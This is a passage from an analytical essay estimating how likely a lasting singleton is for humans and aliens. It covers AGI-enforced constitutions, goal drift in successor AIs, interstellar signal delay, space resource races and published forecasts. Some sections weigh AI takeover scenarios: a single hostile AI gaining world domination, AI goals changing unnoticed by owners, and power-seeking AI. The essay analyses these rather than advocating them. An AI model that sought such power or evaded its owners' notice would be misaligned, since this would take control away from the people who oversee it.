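MacAskill takes his main mechanism from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. In it, a dominant power wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely, so it trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. The power then puts the AGI in charge, or builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when the meaning is unclear. It also stores copies of the AGI's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) in many places. The working systems will change as they learn, so the power periodically reloads an original copy to check that their goals haven't changed. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

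Storing the goals is the easy part. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, and the AGI's weights take up ten trillion bits. With five copies and a yearly check that resets each bit to the majority value, an error survives only if at least three copies flip the same bit in the same year. That would happen about once in 10,000 years, or about once in 800 trillion years with nine copies, where five would have to flip. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, so they don't cover a saboteur who can reach all of them or a flaw in the checking program.

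Two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty, provided each could verify that the other's military AI was loyal to the treaty. A union formed by agreement might then last as long as one formed by conquest, which makes it more reasonable for the formula to use the same P(H) for both. But countries could also use such a treaty to preserve a balance of power, so the same technology could make a multipolar world permanent instead of a singleton.

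MacAskill cares more about whether values last than about whether any particular regime lasts. He calls an effect "persistent path-dependence" if it could easily have gone another way, lasts for a large part of civilization's lifetime, and predictably changes how good the future is. He expects this century to reduce the variance in the future's value by about a third, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

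### Drift and decay

An AGI that never changed would keep its goals but would soon be out of date. To apply its constitution to new inventions and new kinds of people, an AGI has to learn about them, and learning may change its goals. If it builds a series of successors, each with a 99.9% chance of keeping the previous one's goals, the chance that the original goals survive 1,000 replacements is about 37%. Reloading an original copy to check the successors would catch some of these errors. But the copy would have to judge a far more capable system in situations it had never met, and whoever explained those situations could influence its judgment.

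Agents may also deliberately change their own goals, which could either increase drift or end it. MacAskill describes a zealot who makes himself permanently certain of his religion, and a follower who chooses both to obey a teacher and to keep wanting to obey. Preferences like these last because anyone who has them will refuse to change them back.

Hanson doubts that immortality makes values stable. He points out in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but it "consistently rots". He explains in *Will World Government Rot?* that programmers adapt a program to new customers and hardware, and their changes tangle together parts that used to be separate. Each further change then becomes harder, until someone discards the program and writes a new one. Legal systems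 become tangled in a similar way, older firms grow more slowly, and empires decline.

Hanson contrasts these with industries and biospheres, which keep improving because new firms and species replace old ones, whereas nothing would replace a world government that had rotted. He also cites a 2023 study of premodern states by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that states became more vulnerable as they aged.

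Some of these comparisons don't support his conclusion very well. Hanson notes that a firm's chance of dying doesn't seem to depend on its age. Slow growth is dangerous for a firm because faster competitors can take its customers, but a singleton has no competitors. Software decays mostly because people keep changing it to suit new conditions, and a file that nobody edits stays the same.

Hanson accepts part of this in *Our Likely Future Filter*. He writes that after innovation runs out, a world government wouldn't need to be flexible. It would only have to maintain its abilities and its control of Earth, and it could become so entrenched that it was effectively immortal. He and MacAskill therefore both think a permanent world government is possible at that point. Surviving until then is harder, because a new government would face the fastest changes while its methods of control were still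 untested.

In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson says that a world government of any existing kind probably wouldn't last long, but that a more competent kind might. He has in mind futarchy, his proposal that people vote on goals and use betting markets to judge which policies would achieve them. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We shouldn't colonize mars until we have a world government* doubts that a government needs rivals to stay healthy, arguing that internal politics keeps the American government stable and that it would be much the same if no other country could compete with it. That may be true for a few decades, but nobody has observed a large state without rivals for long enough to know whether it would stay true.

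A government could also secure its future in stages. MacAskill imagines leaders who are likely to hold power for 10 years and use that time to secure another 20, then use the 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage lasts twice as long as the one before and carries a 5% risk of losing power, the government has a 36% chance of completing 20 stages, which would take ten million years. If the risk also halves at each stage, its chance of lasting forever is about 90%. Many past rulers used their years in power to secure more, and their regimes still fell, so the argument depends on AI making each stage much safer than it was for them.

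### Signal delay

A radio signal can reach the far side of the Earth in under a tenth of a second. Nothing travels faster than light, so the minimum delay grows in proportion to distance.

| From Earth to | One-way signal | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars | 3–22 minutes | 6–45 minutes |
| Neptune | About 4 hours | About 8 hours |
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star | 4.2 years | 8.5 years |
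| The far side of a galaxy 100,000 light years wide | Up to 100,000 years | Up to 200,000 years |

Even the signal delay to the Moon forces engineers to leave split-second decisions to machines on the spot, as *From territorial scale to distributed agency* points out. But a government could still run the solar system despite its longer delays. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* says that authority once moved only as fast as a runner. The early empires that Taagepera studied extended about a week's ride from their capitals, and in a week light travels about 40 times the distance to Neptune.

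The delays would matter more to faster minds. For an AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person, waiting 22 minutes for news from Mars would be like waiting 15 days. A singleton made of such minds would have to give its outposts more independence than a human government would.

Nobody on Earth could direct events at another star. An order that reached Proxima Centauri would be a response to events there 8.5 years earlier. Monitoring would be difficult too, because rebels who controlled the transmitter could keep sending reassuring reports. If Earth did learn of a revolt, its forces would arrive after a delay of

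T = d/c + d/v

where

- d is the distance to the colony;
- c is the speed of light, at which the news travels to Earth;
- v is the speed of the ships that Earth sends in response.

If a colony at Proxima Centauri revolted, ships from Earth travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would arrive 47 years later. The rebels could spend those years building defences, and if their industry doubled every year, they would probably run out of raw materials before the ships arrived. A threat from Earth would therefore do little to deter them. Any effective police force would have to be there already, and it would be as far from Earth's supervision as the people it policed.

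Human crews would also make control harder to keep. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) notes that a ship carrying a small population to another star would need a form of management that worked across several generations. The people who arrived would never have met anyone in the government they were supposed to obey.

### Uniting before or after expansion

A singleton wouldn't need to command colonies that shared its goals. If it united its home planet before expanding, it could put the same constitution-enforcing AGI on every ship. Each AGI would govern its own star, check its successors against stored originals, and suppress local challenges without asking permission. MacAskill describes small spacecraft that would each carry an AGI and microscopic robots. On arrival, the robots would build industry and an array of radio telescopes to receive further instructions.

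It is debatable whether thousands of such colonies would be one agent. Nobody could make a quick decision for all of them, and AGIs with identical goals might reach different conclusions from different local evidence. The arrangement looks most like Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code, with the same rules in force everywhere. It would be a singleton if the colonies could reliably prevent any rival from arising, even with no central government.

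If several powers expanded before uniting, each would take its own goals to different stars. MacAskill thinks a star system may be much easier to defend than to conquer. If so, the first owners could keep what they had indefinitely. They might trade or give away some systems, but nobody could force them to join a union. A treaty would also be difficult, because each round of bargaining would take years and no power could quickly check whether the others were complying.

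Competition would also affect who lived at the frontier. In *Burning the cosmic commons*, Hanson (1998) argues that if nothing can travel faster than light, selection may eventually determine how colonists there behave. Groups that stop to enjoy a new system fall behind those that quickly launch more ships, so the frontier fills with descendants of those most eager to expand. They would have little reason to turn back and submit to a government.

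Rivals that settled different stars might therefore never unite, and they could settle those stars soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill estimates that the Sun emits enough energy in minutes or hours to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. A power that feared a takeover at home could try to escape it by launching spacecraft first.

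Hanson is much less confident that a government could keep control by fixing its colonies' goals. In *Our Likely Future Filter*, he calls permanently constrained colonies "crazy hard" to achieve. One reason he gives, in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, is that a single colony that breaks away and keeps expanding can undo the government's success everywhere else. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure at each would produce about 100 failures.

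Defenders' advantage would help contain some of these rebels. A colony surrounded by loyal systems might be unable to conquer any of them, and could do little harm. But a rebel colony at the frontier could spread to unclaimed stars, so the government would need to be most careful about frontier colonies, which it could supervise least. It might send loyal probes everywhere as early as possible, to leave no empty space for rebels to claim.

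Hanson thinks a world government would more likely ban interstellar colonies altogether, as in his story about UFOs. One of his readers objected that such a ban would have to hold for about half a billion years, the time Earth has left to support advanced life. To have an even chance of lasting that long, the government could have only about a one in 700 million risk of failing each year. Keeping the risk that low seems very hard for any government that has to keep adapting, though perhaps not for one that has stopped changing.

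These limits apply to every species, because the speed of light is the same everywhere. But species may differ in whether they unite or expand first. A species whose members lived for thousands of years might send crewed ships to several stars before it built advanced AI, and might then be too scattered to unite. A species that developed advanced AI while confined to its planet would have a better chance of forming a singleton that could spread.

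### Taking the solar system

Space could also help one country dominate in the first place. In his essay for Forethought on outgrowing the world, Davidson points out that a country can gain on its rivals by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Some are on Earth, such as the high seas, but the largest is sunlight. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so capturing the rest could in principle increase output a billionfold, if raw materials didn't run out first.

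Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the solar system's resources. By default it might get only 60%, because its rivals could expand into space too. They would also have a strong reason to resist, since a country that took nearly everything could dominate them. But the leading country might convincingly promise to respect their independence on Earth, or gain a lasting advantage by reaching space first.

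A head start would not have to be very long to make the difference. If both sides' space industries began in proportion to their economies and doubled every d months, the ratio of the leader's industry to everyone else's would be

(0.6/0.4) × 2^(T/d)

where T is the leader's head start in months. A 90% share requires a ratio of 9, so the leader has to start about 2.6 doublings early. That is two years and seven months if the industry doubles every year, and less than three months if it doubles every month. The rest of the world, with 40% of output, could reach 90% itself by starting 3.8 doublings early.

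*3 stages of competition for the long term future* also raises the possibility that a weaker power could overtake the leader by being first to build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The post suggests that building one would take 20 to 60 years, and cites a 2013 estimate of about 36 years by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. According to the post, the 2013 estimate allowed too long for making each collector but left out the time needed to refine materials and build infrastructure.

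If construction takes decades, rivals will have plenty of time to notice and respond. Davidson sets aside military intervention, but a nuclear-armed state might threaten war rather than let another country take most of the Sun's energy. But rivals would have less warning than the total construction time suggests if the industry grows fast, because most of the growth comes in the last few doublings.

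Space resources could make a temporary economic lead permanent, even if every country took a share in proportion to its output. Under accelerating growth, a leader might produce 90% of world output for a time, then reach the limits of technology, allowing its rivals to catch up. If it had claimed 90% of the solar system before then, it would keep its lead. Davidson thinks this is plausible even without any special advantage from being first. The leader would not be a singleton if the owners of the other 10% could defend themselves, but it would be in a strong position to claim resources beyond the solar system.

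### Rivals from other stars

A singleton that controlled its whole planetary system might still expect to meet aliens. Tomasik reports Oesterheld's worry that this expectation would push it to build successors it couldn't verify, causing goal drift. An AI that had removed every rival on Earth could then lose control to its own successor.

This pressure would depend on how soon the singleton expects to meet aliens. Hanson estimates that humanity's descendants would meet rapidly expanding aliens in roughly a billion years, which would give a singleton little reason to hurry. If both civilizations expanded at nearly the speed of light, a singleton that spent an extra million years checking its successors would move the eventual border between the two civilizations by only about half a million light years, or 0.05% of the distance it would otherwise have travelled.

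A singleton that thought aliens might be much closer would face a harder choice. It couldn't rely on seeing them in time, since fast-expanding aliens would give little warning. It might compromise by claiming nearby stars with simple probes whose goals it could verify, while slowly developing more capable successors at home. That would reduce the risk of losing its goals, but the probes might lose to a more advanced rival.

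## Published probabilities and a worked estimate for humans and aliens

Published probabilities of a singleton or near-singleton range from much less than 1% to 64%. Most of the spread comes from differences in the questions, since hardly any two estimates cover the same event over the same period.

The economist Bryan Caplan estimated the risk of a totalitarian world government in a book chapter that he quoted on Econlib (2008). In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson (2023) gave his odds for a small project's AI suddenly outgrowing the world. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, have answered *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) and *Will one government govern 80% of Earth's population and economy by 2100?* Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a small market called *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently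 long period*. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates how likely one country is to end up in control after superintelligence arrives.

| Estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | A small project's AI suddenly outgrows the world and its goals change radically | None given | Much less than 1% |
| Caplan | A totalitarian world government forms and lasts at least 1,000 years | Forms within 1,000 years | 5% |
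| Metaculus, one government | One government rules 80% of the world's people and economy | By 2100 | 7% |
| *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* | One country gains a decisive advantage and uses it, without an existential catastrophe | Around the arrival of superintelligence | 17% |
| Kokotajlo, 2019 | One project gains a decisive advantage in a soft takeoff | During the takeoff | 30% or more |
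| Metaculus, singleton | Transformative AI results in a singleton | By 2050 | 33% |
| Bostrom | Earth-originating intelligent life forms a singleton | Eventually | More than 50% |
| Manifold | One superintelligence has no equal for long enough to become more powerful than any single government | By 2300 | 64% |

### What the figures refer to

Hanson's figure is low partly because his scenario has many requirements. One project must find a way to improve its AI that is far faster than any earlier method, works on a very wide range of tasks, and keeps working over many orders of magnitude. The AI must also become an agent with its own goals, those goals must change radically, and the owners must fail to notice. The figure therefore excludes a singleton that forms without any change in the AI's goals, which could happen if the owners used an obedient AI to rule the world.

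Hanson's scenario also excludes leaders that start out large, such as a country that already produces a quarter of world output. *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017) describes a team that is tiny on a global scale and, within hours to months, becomes better than the rest of the world combined at stealing or innovating. Hanson stresses that someone can expect very smart machines and a very fast-growing world economy without expecting this scenario. Christiano accepted that a major power might pull ahead decisively, but he gave no probability.

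Kokotajlo's 30% was the chance that one project would have a decisive advantage. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he allows that the project might be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or might try and fail. If 40% of projects with such an advantage took control, the chance of a takeover would be 12%. He also withdrew his main argument for the 30% estimate. Afterwards he was comfortable predicting only that a decisive advantage is probably more likely this time than it was in the past.

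Caplan's 5% covers only totalitarian governments, so it excludes a democratic world republic or a machine that left people mostly alone. In the same chapter, he raised the figure to 25% if the number of countries falls to one. A world government requires that, so his numbers imply roughly a 20% chance (0.05/0.25 = 0.2) that the world unites under one government within 1,000 years, which is four times the figure people usually quote.

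80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk much lower than Caplan does, but it describes his 5% as the chance of perpetual totalitarianism. His estimate was for totalitarianism that lasts at least 1,000 years, which is more likely. A regime with a 50% chance of lasting 1,000 years would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years if its yearly risk of collapse stayed the same.

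Forecasters on Metaculus gave 33% to a singleton by 2050 but only 7% to a government ruling most of the world by 2100, although the two questions look similar. A machine or a binding alliance could be a singleton without being a government in the ordinary sense, which may explain some of the difference. The 33% may also apply only if transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as farming or industry did. Even then, if every singleton were also a world government, the two figures would be consistent only if transformative AI had at most a 21% chance of arriving by 2050 (0.07/0.33 ≈ 0.21), which looks far too low now. Either the forecasters had other kinds of singleton in mind, or the two groups disagree.

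Neither figure is very reliable. Metaculus's forecast on the singleton question fell from 50%, with a range of 17% to 74%, to 33%, although the number of forecasters rose only from 54 to 59. The question about one government has attracted more forecasters and its forecast has changed less, from 6% to 7%. But such a government would not necessarily be a singleton, because even with 80% of the world's people and output it could still face a nuclear-armed rival.

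The Manifold market has the highest figure and probably deserves the least weight. An agent more powerful than any single government isn't necessarily a singleton, since several governments could still combine against it. The market also runs until 2300, so most people who bet on it can't expect to collect.

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives a two-thirds chance that the leading project tries to put one country in charge, and a one-quarter chance that such an attempt avoids existential catastrophe, for a combined probability of about 17%. It gives a one-third chance that the leading project aims for a multipolar outcome, and a three-quarters chance that this avoids catastrophe, for a combined probability of 25%. The remaining 58% is existential catastrophe. The post includes AI takeovers in that 58% even if a single AI ends up in control, so the probability of one agent in charge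 can depend heavily on how outcomes are categorized.

By Bostrom's definition, that AI would be a singleton. The post's chance of a singleton would be 46% if half of the catastrophes were of this kind, or 75% if all of them were. Some of its multipolar outcomes might also count as singletons. In one, the nuclear powers put all advanced AI development in a single data centre complex and build one superintelligence to serve all their governments. Among futures without a catastrophe, the same forecast gives a 40% chance of a singleton (17/42).

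### Surveys of takeoff speed and AI catastrophe

Expert surveys have covered parts of the problem. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which Müller and Bostrom asked AI researchers how soon superintelligence would follow machines that could do most human jobs. The median answer was a 10% chance within 2 years and a 75% chance within 30. Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence gave 15% and 90%, while a group of the most cited AI researchers gave 5% and 50%.

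These answers are more than a decade old, and some people now expect a faster takeoff. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will surpass the top human geniuses in 90% of fields less than a year after it can do 90% of knowledge work jobs. He gives the same chance that, within two years, AI will be able to produce a century of technological progress in one year. But a fast takeoff produces a singleton only if the leader stays ahead of its rivals throughout, and neither the survey nor Alexander's figures measure that.

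In another survey, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers what an AI catastrophe would look like if one happened, and 75 replied. The survey described five scenarios, only one of which involved a single hostile AI that quickly became capable of complete world domination. It also included a category for other scenarios. The paper reports that respondents thought all the scenarios roughly equally likely, which gives the single AI roughly a one-in-six share. Someone who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% would then give this scenario about 3%. The survey provides no evidence about singletons that benefit people, or about unification by treaty.

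Alexander thinks there is a 40% chance that the United States and China agree by treaty to a well-designed pause before AI becomes impossible to stop. *AI 2040* gives a 3–15% chance that Plan A is adopted, but Plan A is one particular plan, whereas many possible agreements would count towards Alexander's 40%. His figure would be a poor estimate of P(A), because two governments can pause AI together while remaining separate.

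### An illustration with the four-step formula

None of these sources gives a value for every step in the chain from a lead to lasting control. The numbers below are guesses, chosen to show how the formula behaves:

- P(L) = 0.5, the chance of a large lead;
- P(C|L) = 0.4, the chance that a leader turns such a lead into control;
- P(A) = 0.3, the chance of unification by other means if no leader takes control;
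- P(H) = 0.7, the chance that control lasts.

The chance of a takeover is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. In 30% of futures without a takeover, the parties unite anyway, which adds 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The chance of unified control is therefore 0.44. Multiplying by 0.7, the chance that this control lasts, gives about 0.31 for a lasting singleton.

| Case | L | C, given L | A | H | Lasting singleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
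| Starting values | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| A more cohesive species | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.39 |
| A species of hostile colonies | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Large leads are rare and hard to use | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.23 |
| Large leads are common and easy to use | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.48 |

Raising the species' chance of uniting by agreement by half adds only 8 percentage points. Hostile colonies are less likely to unite by agreement but more likely to be united by conquest, and the two effects nearly cancel. The two bottom rows, which describe different views about technological leads, are 25 points apart. Much of that disagreement is about whether AI research accelerates and whether rivals can copy the results in time. Because these are questions about machines, the answers would be similar on any planet. On these inputs, uncertainty that all species share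 changes the estimate about three times as much as the difference between an ordinary species and a more cohesive one.

A big enough difference between species would reverse this. P(A) would have to rise from 0.3 to about 0.76 to match the 25-point gap. That rise is implausible for a species only somewhat more cooperative than ours, but plausible for one whose members all descend from a single recent clone. Some of the uncertainty about leads is also specific to each species or planet. A planet without usable uranium, or a species that gambles readily, could have a much higher P(C|L) than Earth.

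P(H) can affect the final answer more than anything else in the table, and its value depends on the period chosen. If "lasts" means 1,000 years, a 70% chance of lasting requires a yearly risk of collapse of about 0.036%, roughly a fifteenth of the rate for large human empires. At the empires' rate, P(H) would be about 0.005 and the final answer would fall from 31% to 0.2%. If AI made a regime almost impossible to overthrow, as MacAskill thinks it could, the answer would instead approach 44%. Most of this uncertainty applies to both humans and aliens, since any species could use the same machines to keep its rulers in power.

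### Steps that rise and fall together

The formula is correct as long as each probability takes the earlier steps into account. This is easy to forget when estimating the steps separately, but it matters because some of the same conditions affect several steps.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government. It gives no probability, but says this is more likely if the intelligence explosion is fast and long and the project needs little from outsiders. Each of these conditions would make a large lead more likely and easier to turn into control.

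Suppose a fast, concentrated explosion and a slow, widely shared one are equally likely. In the fast case, P(L) is 0.8 and P(C|L) is 0.7. In the slow case, they are 0.2 and 0.1. The chance of a takeover is the average of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which is 29%. Averaging each probability first gives 0.5 and 0.4, the same as the starting values above, and multiplying those gives only 20%.

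Using the averages understates P(C|L), because four-fifths of the large leads occur in the fast case, where leaders usually succeed. The correct value is 0.58. With the other inputs unchanged, this raises the chance of a lasting singleton from 31% to 35%.

P(A) can also change when P(L) does. Suppose the parties unite 15% of the time when nobody is far ahead, and 55% of the time when someone has a large lead but hasn't used it to take control, because the leader can offer a treaty that others hardly dare refuse. With the starting values, these rates average out to a P(A) of 0.3. If P(L) then rises to 0.8, unused leads become more common and P(A) rises to 0.43. The chance of a lasting singleton is then 43%, compared with 37% if P(A) is left at 0.3. A higher P(L) could instead lower P(A), since a leader has the most reason to sign a treaty while its lead is small.

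A coalition of countries could take charge partly by agreement and partly by force, if its members joined together, reached superintelligence first and then dominated everyone else. Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of project to become a world government, because its own government can take it over. A coalition would have more military power, might control the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer rivals outside. The formula can count such a coalition as either a leader or a union, but not both.

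Ignoring dependence can also make a probability too small, especially when there are many steps. Hanson argues that very sudden advances are rare in technology, that advances which improve a broad range of abilities are rare, and that few powerful technologies stay secret within one project for long. If an advance had a 10% chance of being sudden, a 10% chance of being broad and a 10% chance of staying secret, and these were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.1%. But a sudden advance may be more likely to stay secret, because rivals have less time to discover it. If a sudden advance had a 50% chance of being broad, and a sudden and broad one had a 50% chance of staying secret, the chance of all three would be 2.5%, which is 25 times as high.

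Carlsmith handles this better in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He estimates the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and arrives at about 5% for an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power. He later raised this to more than 10%. The same method would work for estimating the probability of a singleton, although it doesn't make the individual guesses any more reliable.

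### Averages over alien species

The average probability across alien species can differ from the probability for a typical species. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of species, one with a 0.1 chance of forming a singleton and the other with a 0.9 chance. The average is 0.5, although no species has that chance. An estimate of 0.5 is right for a species whose kind is unknown, but it is off by 0.4 once the kind is known.

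Putting average traits into the formula doesn't solve this problem. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of species, and P(L) and P(C|L) are both 0.1 for one kind and both 0.9 for the other. The chance of a takeover is then 1% for the first kind and 81% for the second, which averages 41%. A species with the average values would have a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5).

Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that when uncertain probabilities are multiplied, the whole distribution matters, because one low value is enough to make the product low. If P(L) and P(C|L) were each equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, independently of each other, the average chance of a takeover would be 25%, but in three cases out of four the chance would be 9% or less. Most species could therefore have a chance well below the average.

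A figure of 0.5 could also mean that all species have the same chance and we don't know what it is. The difference becomes clear when we ask about several species or try to learn from what happens to humans.

| What the 0.5 stands for | Chance that ten randomly chosen species all form singletons | Chance for the next species if humans form one |
|---|---|---|
| Every species has a 0.5 chance | 0.1% | 50% |
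| Half of species have a 0.1 chance and half have 0.9 | 0.1% | 50%, or 82% if it is the same kind as humans |
| All species have the same chance, equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 | 17% | 82% |

In the last row, a human singleton would be strong evidence that the shared chance is 0.9, so we should expect most other species to form singletons too. In the middle row, we would learn a lot about species like ours and nothing about the rest. Our situation is closest to the last row because the worked example has large shared uncertainty, at least for species that spread technology and resolve conflicts roughly as we do.
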